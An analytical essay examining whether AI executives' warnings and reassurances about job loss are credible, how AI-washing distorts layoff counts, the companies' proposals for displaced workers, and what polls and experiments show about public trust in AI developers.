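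Still, a company that warns of job loss doesn't bear all of this harm itself. If the public blames four large AI companies equally, the one that issued the warning receives a quarter of the hostility but all of any credit for honesty. Amodei also made his forecast before the hostility had grown to its present level, so he may have underestimated the harm.

A motive to exaggerate weakens executives' warnings about job loss as evidence of what they believe, without making them worthless. A warning is still evidence if executives who don't believe it are less likely to give it. To use invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that executives privately expect mass job loss. If those who expect it would warn the public 80% of the time, and those who don't would do so 40% of the time for the publicity, hearing a warning should raise the 30% to 46% (0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8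 + 0.7 × 0.4)). The motive also has no bearing on whether the forecast is correct, which depends on what employers do.

### Is the reassurance marketing too?

AI companies have reasons to reassure people about job loss. Reassurance presents AI as a helpful colleague, and it can make governments seem less likely to tax or restrict a company, which raises the company's value to investors. Companies also give up nothing by speaking optimistically about the future of work.

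| Audience | What a warning offers or threatens | What reassurance offers or threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | A market as large as the wage bill | Lower political risk, but a smaller market |
| Business customers | Savings on wages | Less resistance from staff |
| Governments | A reason to regulate and tax | A reason to wait |
| Workers and voters | Fear, or time to prepare | Calm, or a false sense of security |

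The timing made people suspicious, because when Altman spoke in Sydney, OpenAI was preparing to file for a share sale that could value it at $1 trillion and raise at least $60 billion, according to the Reuters story in Claims Journal. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. 华尔街见闻's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, attributes the change of tone partly to the share sales, and also to public hostility, the lack of job losses in the statistics, and AI that cost more and performed worse than its makers had promised.

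If critics use the wish to impress investors to explain both why leaders predicted mass unemployment in 2025 and why they stopped in 2026, they could use it to explain anything leaders said. The explanation is more useful if it distinguishes between types of investor. Venture capitalists look for a small chance of an enormous market, while pension funds buying shares on the stock exchange may worry more about lawsuits and hostile legislation. If so, leaders trying to impress investors would soften their message as a share sale approaches and keep it soft until the sale is over.

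Altman's statement in May fits this, but Amodei's behaviour mostly doesn't. Amodei softened his message in May, but in June, before Anthropic's share sale, he again raised the possibility of permanent job loss. He was still talking about risks to employment in December, a few weeks after the November 19 sale, which the Associated Press called the biggest ever. Altman's statement also has an innocent explanation, which is that he expected job losses by 2026, saw few, and changed his mind.

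Better evidence would come from what leaders say to different audiences or under different penalties. American companies that offer shares to the public must describe their main business risks, and investors can sue them over misleading statements. A leader who believes that AI will cause 20% unemployment should list the political consequences there. Internal plans and emails, which sometimes come out in lawsuits, would show whether executives privately expect what they predict in public. Axios reports that other AI executives had privately told its journalists of the same fear about jobs. This counts a little in Amodei's favour, although executives may tailor what they tell journalists even in private.

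Actions that cost money are even more informative. A company that expects AI to do the work of junior staff should be hiring fewer of them, and one that wants a tax on its own revenue should lobby for it. Publishing awkward results is informative too. McCrory's findings undercut the chief executive's best-known forecast, which suggests that Anthropic does not make its economists repeat the company's position. But the findings appeared shortly before a share sale, when reassuring news about jobs was welcome, so they are not clear evidence of the economists' independence.

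### AI-washing

Employers have their own reasons to exaggerate what AI does. AI-washing means blaming AI for layoffs made for other reasons, such as falling sales or overhiring. It may make a struggling company look to investors like a modern one that is saving money. Andreessen calls AI a "silver-bullet excuse" for such cuts.

The most widely circulated figure is that nearly 60% of hiring managers use AI as an excuse for layoffs and hiring freezes because it is received better than the real reasons. It comes from *Gen Z turning its back on AI isn't irrational* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which qualifies the claim with "reportedly" and gives no details of the survey. Even if the figure is accurate, it is a share of managers, not of layoffs. If all managers laid off the same number of people, and 60% of them used the excuse for one layoff in ten, the excuse would account for 6% of layoffs.

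Company announcements are often too vague to check. Axios reports that when the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike cut 500 jobs in 2025, it cited an "inflection point" in the market and technology, "with AI reshaping every industry". That statement would be true whether software had taken over those workers' jobs or the company just wanted lower costs.

AI-washing could also help explain why companies blamed AI for far fewer layoffs in October 2026 than in May, since AI became a worse excuse as it became less popular. But its unpopularity would also encourage companies that had replaced people with AI to give another reason. The count of layoffs attributed to AI can therefore be too high or too low, and the direction of the error may have changed during the year.

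Even if companies are AI-washing their layoffs, AI may also be reducing hiring. Lichtenberg cites a Harvard working paper, based on 62 million workers, which found that junior hiring fell by nearly 8% within six quarters at companies that adopted AI. These companies left vacancies unfilled rather than dismissing staff. Companies may be exaggerating AI's part in the layoffs they announce while not mentioning its effect on hiring.

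Altman uses the term "AI-washing" himself. He is probably right that it happens, but OpenAI also benefits when people stop blaming its products for job cuts.

### What the companies propose for displaced workers

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published plans for an economy with less work. In April 2026 OpenAI released a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which warned that AI could erode the taxes on wages that pay for the social safety net. It proposed taxing corporate profits and capital gains more and labour less, and raised the idea of a "robot tax" on automated work. It also suggested a 32-hour week without loss of pay and a public wealth fund, partly financed by AI companies, that would pay returns to citizens. Altman compared the package to the New Deal. Later that month, OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) presented a framework covering 921 occupations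 and stressed that a job won't necessarily disappear because AI can do its tasks. The two papers leave very different impressions, but they are compatible if the first is a plan for a bad outcome and the second an estimate of how likely that outcome is.

According to Hall in Free Systems, Anthropic's October 2025 paper discussed taxes on computing power, sovereign wealth funds and "Automation Adjustment Assistance", modelled on the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Amodei's June essay added better statistics, tax breaks for companies that keep staff, training subsidies and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job. For example, insurance that covered half the loss would pay $5,000 a year to a worker whose salary fell from $40,000 to $30,000. According to 凤凰网, if demand for human labour fell permanently,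 Amodei would tax AI companies and capital gains to pay for a basic income, and give every citizen a capital account.

To limit assistance to people displaced by automation, officials would have to decide whether Denise's son lost his job because of AI, when his employer had also stopped selling home insurance in two states and sent work to Manila. They could hardly rely on the employer's word, because AI is a useful excuse for layoffs. Wage insurance for everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, would avoid the problem but cost more.

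How much the government could raise also depends on what it taxes. In 2025 Amodei suggested to Axios a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue that AI companies earn when people use their models, and admitted that it was not in his economic interest. Axios thought it could raise trillions of dollars. Raising $1 trillion a year would require AI companies to have revenue of about $33 trillion, roughly what the whole US economy produces. At the insurance company, a clerk costs $5 per message and the chatbot 50 cents, so a 3% tax would raise 1.5 cents for each message the chatbot handles instead of a clerk. As AI gets cheaper, companies have more reason to replace people, but the tax raises less from each replacement. Most of the gain goes to the insurer, which saves $4.50 per message. If it kept all of that as profit, the existing 21% federal tax on profits would take about 95 cents, so OpenAI's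 idea of taxing profits more heavily would apply to a much larger sum.

Hall objects that companies that cause a disruption can't credibly write the settlement for it. He argues that major American social contracts came out of conflict. Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from strikes and from populists such as Huey Long. He calls a plan from the AI companies "a settlement offer from one party to a negotiation that has not yet begun", and says the people affected don't yet know what they want. If mass job loss arrives, he expects them to demand far more than a 32-hour week, including bans on AI in whole sectors and a right for workers to refuse automation.

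This is a good argument that the companies' plans won't be final, but not an argument against the plans themselves. A tax on profits works the same way whoever proposed it, and Congress can adopt the idea and change the rate. Settlements also don't always come from below. Bismarck's conservative government introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s, although one of its aims was to weaken the socialists, which partly supports Hall's point.

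Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment is harsher. He calls OpenAI's paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", meaning that generous plans for a distant future distract from opposition to rules today. OpenAI's president helped fund the super PAC that fought state regulation of AI, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports regulation. This spending makes Leicht's charge more plausible for OpenAI than for Anthropic, though the president's money is not the company's, and both groups were fighting over safety rules rather than over who should pay displaced workers.

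Hall would rather AI companies measured the disruption than designed the response. They could publish data on how people use AI, track signs of displacement, and help build support that starts automatically when those signs reach a set level. But a company that supplies the figures would influence when payments begin, and may also be paying for them. Government statisticians would need direct access to the usage records so that chief executives, whatever their outlook, could not decide what counts as a job lost to AI.

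## Trust in AI developers and what moves it

Trust in an AI company partly determines whether people believe its forecast about jobs or its plan for displaced workers. In August 2026, most young Americans distrusted each of nine well-known technology leaders on AI. Some of the nine had warned of job loss and others had dismissed the idea, so it is hard to tell whether either message affects trust.

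### The parts of trust

Trust in developers is the belief that the companies building AI are competent, honest and mindful of the public's interests. People can believe one of these things without the others. Suppose a company announces that its new model can do all the work of an insurance clerk. Denise, whose son is a clerk, may think the company can build such a model and is telling the truth about it, but distrust the company because it doesn't seem to care what happens to him. If a rival promises that no clerk will lose a job, she may think its managers mean well but don't know what they are talking about.

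Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, describes a survey of 1,048 American adults that the polling company Morning Consult carried out on May 6, 2026. Respondents said which of 32 statements about US AI companies they agreed with, and some of the statements correspond to a particular part of trust:

| Part of trust | Favourable statement | Agree | Unfavourable statement | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
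| Competence | They are innovative and their technology is impressive | 24% | – | – |
| Honesty | They are upfront about limitations and risks | 13% | They dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns | 33% |
| Goodwill | They sincerely want to limit harm | 13% | They put profit before the public good | 31% |
| Overall | Their leaders are credible and trustworthy | 12% | The people who run them are not trustworthy | 28% |

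Americans seem to doubt the companies' honesty and goodwill more than their competence. But at least 60% (100 − 12 − 28) agreed with neither statement about the leaders, so many people may not have a firm view of them. Some people also doubt the companies' competence. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded 1,087 adults talking about AI in their own words, and a few said that even the people building it don't seem to be in control.

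Trust in a company is also different from trust in its product. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 American survey to measure trust in AI companies, AI technology and the government separately. People with more trust in the companies or the technology were less supportive of restrictions on AI, while those with more trust in the government were more supportive.

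Americans seem to trust ChatGPT more than they trust OpenAI, the company that makes it, according to Morning Consult's figures. In the spring of 2026, net trust (the share of people who trust something minus the share who distrust it) was +18 for ChatGPT and +9 for OpenAI, partly because many people who know the chatbot have no opinion of the company.

None of these polls measures whether a company deserves trust. An advertising campaign could raise trust in a careless company, and a scandal at one company could lower trust in a careful rival. People can also trust a product too much. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, in which a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgment, compared with 16% of other employees.

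### Using a chatbot and distrusting its maker

The share of Americans who say they use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in ten AI brands rose to 12.1 in October 2025, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. The share who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll also found in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew more negative. Gizmodo's *Gen Z's Use of AI Is Plateauing* reports a Gallup survey of more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29, which found that even daily users had become more sceptical.

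A person can use a chatbot every day and distrust the company that made it without contradiction. Suppose Denise's son loses his job and asks a chatbot to draft his application letters. He only has to trust the software with a task he can check, since he can read each letter before he sends it, and a bad one wastes only a minute. He can't check the company's claim that AI will create plenty of new jobs by 2030, so he would have to trust its honesty and judgement to believe it. Giving up the chatbot in protest also wouldn't bring his job back, and other applicants would still be using theirs.

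Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,000 adults in August. Overall, 72% of respondents said they would support pausing or slowing AI development to allow more careful evaluation of each new model, as did 78% of people who use AI daily. Among these daily users, 72% said a pause would increase their trust in AI models, but only 54% said it would increase their trust in the companies. The sample was not random, so these figures are less reliable than those from a good random poll.

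Use and trust can also rise together. In Japan, ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Gemini each gained about 15.5 percentage points in users in the year to April 2026, and trust in both rose. Growing use is therefore weak evidence of whether people trust a company.

### How much people trust the companies

The Bentley-Gallup survey has asked Americans since 2023 how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In 2026, 27% said "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 but still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults aged 18 to 29, the figure fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Republicans remained the most trusting political group, although their figure fell from 41% to 35%.

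This question covers any business that uses AI, not just AI developers, so someone who answers "not at all" may be thinking of an insurer that makes customers deal with a chatbot. Morning Consult asked about AI companies specifically, and the share of people who said they could trust them to use AI responsibly was 14 points lower than the share who said they could not. Net trust by the same measure was −18 points for large technology companies, −28 for the federal government, −6 for respondents' own employers and +16 for respondents themselves.

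The same company's daily tracking survey gives a more favourable picture. It names one brand at a time and asks whether people trust it to do the right thing. These are the results for four brands in March and April 2026:

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | Don't know or no opinion | Net trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 |
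| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 |

All four have positive net trust, even though AI companies in general scored −14. People may think of a product they like when they see a familiar name, rather than the news stories they associate with "AI companies." The brand question also let people say they had no opinion, and about three quarters did so for Anthropic. A headline such as "Americans distrust AI companies" can therefore be accurate about the industry as a whole but wrong about most of its best-known names.

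Many people trust AI brands, but an unusually large number distrust them. Morning Consult tracks 198 product categories with at least four brands each, and AI had the tenth-highest share of distrust among people who had heard of the brands, in the same range as cryptocurrency and prescription medicines.

Trust varies with income and party. People earning at least $100,000 gave AI companies a net score of +11, while those earning less than $50,000 gave them −22. Among Democrats, average net trust in the ten brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while among Republicans it stayed near 18. Axios (2026) found a similar split in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly reputation ranking of well-known companies. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The parties therefore seem more divided over trust in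 the companies than over the speed of AI.

### Leaders who warned and leaders who reassured

In August 2026 CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 (sample size per Denver7) whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. According to TechSpot, 35% trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, 31% Sam Altman, 30% Elon Musk, 29% Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, 26% Sundar Pichai and 24% Dario Amodei. Jensen Huang ranked between Zuckerberg and Pichai. Peter Thiel and Alex Karp of Palantir came last, with 21% and 19%.

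News reports disagree on how many young people distrusted Altman. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, says 69%, which matches TechSpot's report that 31% trusted him. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* says about 75%. Gizmodo rounded most of its figures, and its figure for Altman is probably a mistake.

The "trust" and "don't trust" shares add up to 100% for every leader for whom TechSpot and Wilkins give both, so "don't trust" must include people who had barely heard of the person. This matters most for Amodei. If 60% of respondents knew nothing about him and all of them chose "don't trust", his 24% trust share would come entirely from the other 40%, and 60% of that group (24/40) would trust him. The real share who knew nothing about him is unknown, but 73% of adults had no opinion of his company, Anthropic, in the Morning Consult survey. Anthropic also ranked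 15th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which would be unlikely if hostility to it were widespread.

Amodei had warned of mass unemployment, Huang had dismissed the idea, and Altman had done both. A majority distrusted all three, so neither approach has been enough to win over most young people. The poll can't show that their statements made no difference, because the leaders also differ in fame, politics and what their companies sell, and nobody knows how much young people would have trusted Amodei if he had kept quiet. With a margin of error of about 3 points (98/√1,088), the gap of two to five points between Amodei and Huang could be mostly chance.

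Changes over time are slightly more informative. Between April 2025, a month before Amodei's forecast, and April 2026, net trust in Anthropic rose by 1.4 points while net trust in OpenAI fell by 2.2 points. The forecast therefore did not visibly damage trust in Anthropic. But if Morning Consult interviewed 2,000 people a month about each company, chance alone could produce changes of three to five points. Most Americans also had no existing opinion of Anthropic for the forecast to change.

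### Job expectations and trust across countries

Expecting job losses does not seem to determine whether people trust AI developers. South Koreans and Australians were equally pessimistic about jobs, and more pessimistic than anyone else in Pew's international survey, but Morning Consult found net trust in ChatGPT of 47 in South Korea and 7 in Australia. In India, where many people fear for their own jobs, net trust was 73, compared with 18 in the United States.

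These comparisons are limited because they concern a product rather than its maker, and because people in some countries give pollsters more favourable answers about almost everything. Even so, a 40-point difference between two countries with the same national expectation suggests that people can expect AI to eliminate jobs without turning against the companies that sell it. South Koreans may see AI as an industry in which their country can win, or expect more help if they lose their jobs, but Morning Consult's figures can't confirm either guess.

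### A common cause

Within one country, fear of job loss and distrust of AI developers could go together without either causing the other. Suppose half of 1,000 workers distrust big business. Of these, 80% fear for their own jobs and 80% distrust AI developers. Among the other 500, both figures are 30%. Within each group, workers who fear for their jobs are no more likely than the rest to distrust developers.

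| | Fear for their job | Of whom distrust developers | Do not fear for their job | Of whom distrust developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust big business | 400 | 320 | 100 | 80 |
| Do not distrust big business | 150 | 45 | 350 | 105 |
| All workers | 550 | 365 (66%) | 450 | 185 (41%) |

In this example, people distrust AI developers because of their opinion of big business, so the same 550 people would still distrust developers if a company convinced everyone that their job was safe. A pollster who asked only about jobs and AI companies would find distrust among 66% of workers who fear for their jobs and 41% of the rest, and might wrongly conclude that the fear causes the distrust. To avoid this mistake, the pollster could also ask about big business and compare fearful workers with others who hold the same opinion of it.

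Several polls suggest that such a common cause exists. Fortune (2025) reported in September that, according to Gallup, Americans' opinion of big business had worsened since 2010, long before ChatGPT. That December, Fortune (2025) reported that young Americans had low confidence in the government, political parties and mainstream media. In a separate Generation Lab poll for Axios, 36% of young adults trusted neither party to bring down the cost of living, a larger share than trusted either one. Laughlin also notes that Gen Z, people born roughly between 1997 and 2012, trusts consumer brands in general less than older people do.

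Something about AI itself probably contributed to the decline too, because general distrust of institutions has built up over many years, while young people's trust in businesses' use of AI fell by a third in a single year. Laughlin points out that trust began to fall in late 2025 amid news of layoffs that companies attributed to AI, as well as news unrelated to jobs, about harm to chatbot users' mental health and privacy and the spread of deepfakes.

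The causation could also run the other way. People who already distrust AI companies may find it easier to believe that those companies will put them out of work.

### What experiments can tell us

A survey experiment can separate these possibilities. Battiston and colleagues came close in their study of politicians' statements in three countries, which ended by asking participants to rate their trust in "tech tycoons" from 0 to 10. However, the paper's text and tables don't report whether the statements changed these ratings. Comparing the 2,650 people who read the pessimistic statement with the 3,304 who read nothing could detect an effect as small as about 0.05 standard deviations (1.96 × √(1/2,650 + 1/3,304)), so even a null result would be informative.

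The question is flawed because the pessimistic and balanced statements warned that "tech tycoons" might take most of the benefits. A drop in trust among their readers might show only that people remembered the phrase. "Tycoon" is also unflattering and covers owners whose companies don't build AI.

The study also found that even the optimistic statement slightly raised support for regulation, so good news about AI and jobs evidently didn't make people want to regulate the companies less. This is only indirect evidence about trust, because someone can want stricter rules for a company without thinking its managers dishonest.

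Bullock and colleagues mention a study by Heinrich and Witko (2024) in which presenting AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. The message might have lowered their trust in companies, or they might have trusted companies as much as before but wanted the government to deal with unemployment.

A different worry is that human-like descriptions of AI shift responsibility away from the people who build it. Rehak made this argument about calling AI systems agents. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026 and analysed the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages about either language models or systems that recommend films and products. In one version the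 software "thinks" and "makes decisions", and in the other it has "mechanisms" and companies use it.

Before and after reading a text, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by their responsibility for a harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Human-like wording in the text had little or no effect on how much responsibility people assigned to the developer. A few pages of such language therefore don't seem to make people hold companies less responsible, although years of it might.

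Another 97 participants read articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, they had a much worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make it safe, but they did not clearly hold developers more responsible. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 3.27 for responsibility, which means that the answers were 3.27 times as likely if there was no change as if there was one. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would now put the chance of no change at only 77% (3.27/4.27).

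Ranking is also a poor way to detect a general rise in blame, because a reader who came to blame the user, the developer and the software twice as much would still rank them in the same order. Holding someone responsible isn't the same as distrusting them. Patients hold a surgeon responsible for an operation partly because they trusted the surgeon to do it. The loss of confidence in safety testing is closer to a loss of trust, because it concerns whether anyone, including the developers, is competent to prevent harm.

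### An experiment that would settle more

No one in these experiments read a message from an AI company about jobs. A direct test would randomly assign people to six groups. The first would read an unrelated text. The second would read a warning of job loss from an AI company's chief executive, the third a reassurance from the executive, and the fourth the executive's admission that an earlier warning was wrong. The fifth would read the same warning as the second, but from an economist with no stake in AI, to show whether the speaker matters. The sixth would read the executive's warning together with a promise that costs the company money, such as support for a tax on its own revenue.

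The researchers would measure competence, honesty and goodwill separately, because a warning could make a company seem more honest but less caring, and the two effects might cancel out in a single question about trust. They should also ask about rival companies, since one executive's warning may lower trust in the whole industry, and survey everyone again some months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 1,570 people (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1²). Six groups would need about 9,400 people, fewer than Battiston and colleagues surveyed.

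If distrust of developers comes mainly from distrust of big business, as in the common-cause explanation, the executive's messages should change what people expect for jobs without changing how much they trust the company. If job fears drive the distrust, a reassuring message should raise trust at least for a while, provided people believe it.

### Policy or publicity

In spring 2026, graduating students booed speakers who praised AI. One speaker, a record-company executive, told the audience at Middle Tennessee State University to "deal with it". In the Brookings commentary *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI*, Stewart and Tanner (2026) argue that companies can't fix this distrust by changing what they say. In their view, young people know AI well and object to real harm to their thinking, jobs, relationships and environment, and they grew up with social media companies that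 also promised to improve the world. Stewart and Tanner conclude that only binding protections, such as labour, copyright and environmental rules, will restore trust. Brookings receives money from Microsoft, but this doesn't explain the conclusion, because binding rules would restrict Microsoft too.

Companies' conduct supports part of this argument. In late 2025 OpenAI tested app suggestions inside ChatGPT. Many users mistook them for advertisements, and the company withdrew them within days. In February 2026 it announced a trial of real advertisements. After that, users may reasonably give little weight to the company's next assurance. On jobs, Just Capital found that only 5% of 1,002 large American companies had publicly linked workforce changes to AI within the past year. If the others are using AI to reduce hiring, young people have some reason to think that companies aren't telling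 them everything.

People in the industry explain the backlash against AI differently. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wanted companies to explain better why AI would be good for families. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, largely attributed the backlash to a lack of products that "regular people" like, according to an August 2026 TechCrunch article by Sarah Perez quoted in the forum post *AI Crisis of Trust*. Amodei called the problem a "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry. Chesky's explanation has some support, since only 21% of Americans agreed that AI companies build products useful for normal people. But chatbot use kept growing after trust began to fall, so more useful products may not be enough to restore it.

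The evidence that publicity increases trust in AI developers is weak. The experiment with mock news articles suggests that good news about AI changes opinion less than bad news does. Executives had been softening their forecasts since May 2026, but most young people still distrusted them in August. There was no earlier round of the same poll, so it is unclear whether trust would have been lower without the softer forecasts.

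Stewart and Tanner don't show that policy raises trust either. The most direct evidence is a Just Capital survey in which 51% of Americans said a pause in AI development would increase their trust in AI companies. Only 18% said it would do so "a lot", and people are not very good at predicting their own reactions. Supporters of a pause may also have said yes just to endorse the idea. But 31% of opponents also said a pause would increase their trust, and this is the most persuasive part of the result because they had no such reason to say yes.

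Europe provides a rough test of the Brookings argument. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in 2024, and the United States has no comparable law. In April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT averaged 20 in the seven EU countries that Morning Consult tracks, only slightly above 18 in the United States. Over the previous year, it rose in the six of those EU countries for which Laughlin gives a change and fell slightly in the United States, which would fit the argument. But it rose just as much in Britain, which is outside the EU. The act also does little to protect people from losing their jobs to AI, so it isn't quite the kind of policy that Stewart and Tanner have in mind.

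Policy on jobs alone would probably not be enough to build trust in AI developers. When Just Capital asked supporters of a pause what they most wanted developers to address during it, 10% named job loss, half as many as named data privacy or safety. Americans trust the federal government even less than AI companies to use AI responsibly, so they may doubt that it would enforce new rules. Still, in the CNBC poll of young people, 40% preferred that the federal government set the rules and 36% preferred an independent expert body, while only 8% wanted no regulation.

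Laws can also help people who never come to trust the companies. Diners eat in restaurants they know nothing about because health inspectors can close a dirty kitchen. If the law guaranteed Denise's son wage insurance and several months' notice, he would have less need to know whether an AI company's chief executive meant well. A government could therefore protect workers while trust in developers hardly changed, so polls on that trust would be a poor measure of whether the policy had worked.

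State laws could provide a better test than comparisons between countries. If Stewart and Tanner are right, young people's trust should rise in states that adopt binding protections, relative to similar states that don't. If better communication is what raises trust, it should rise in both groups after a national campaign.
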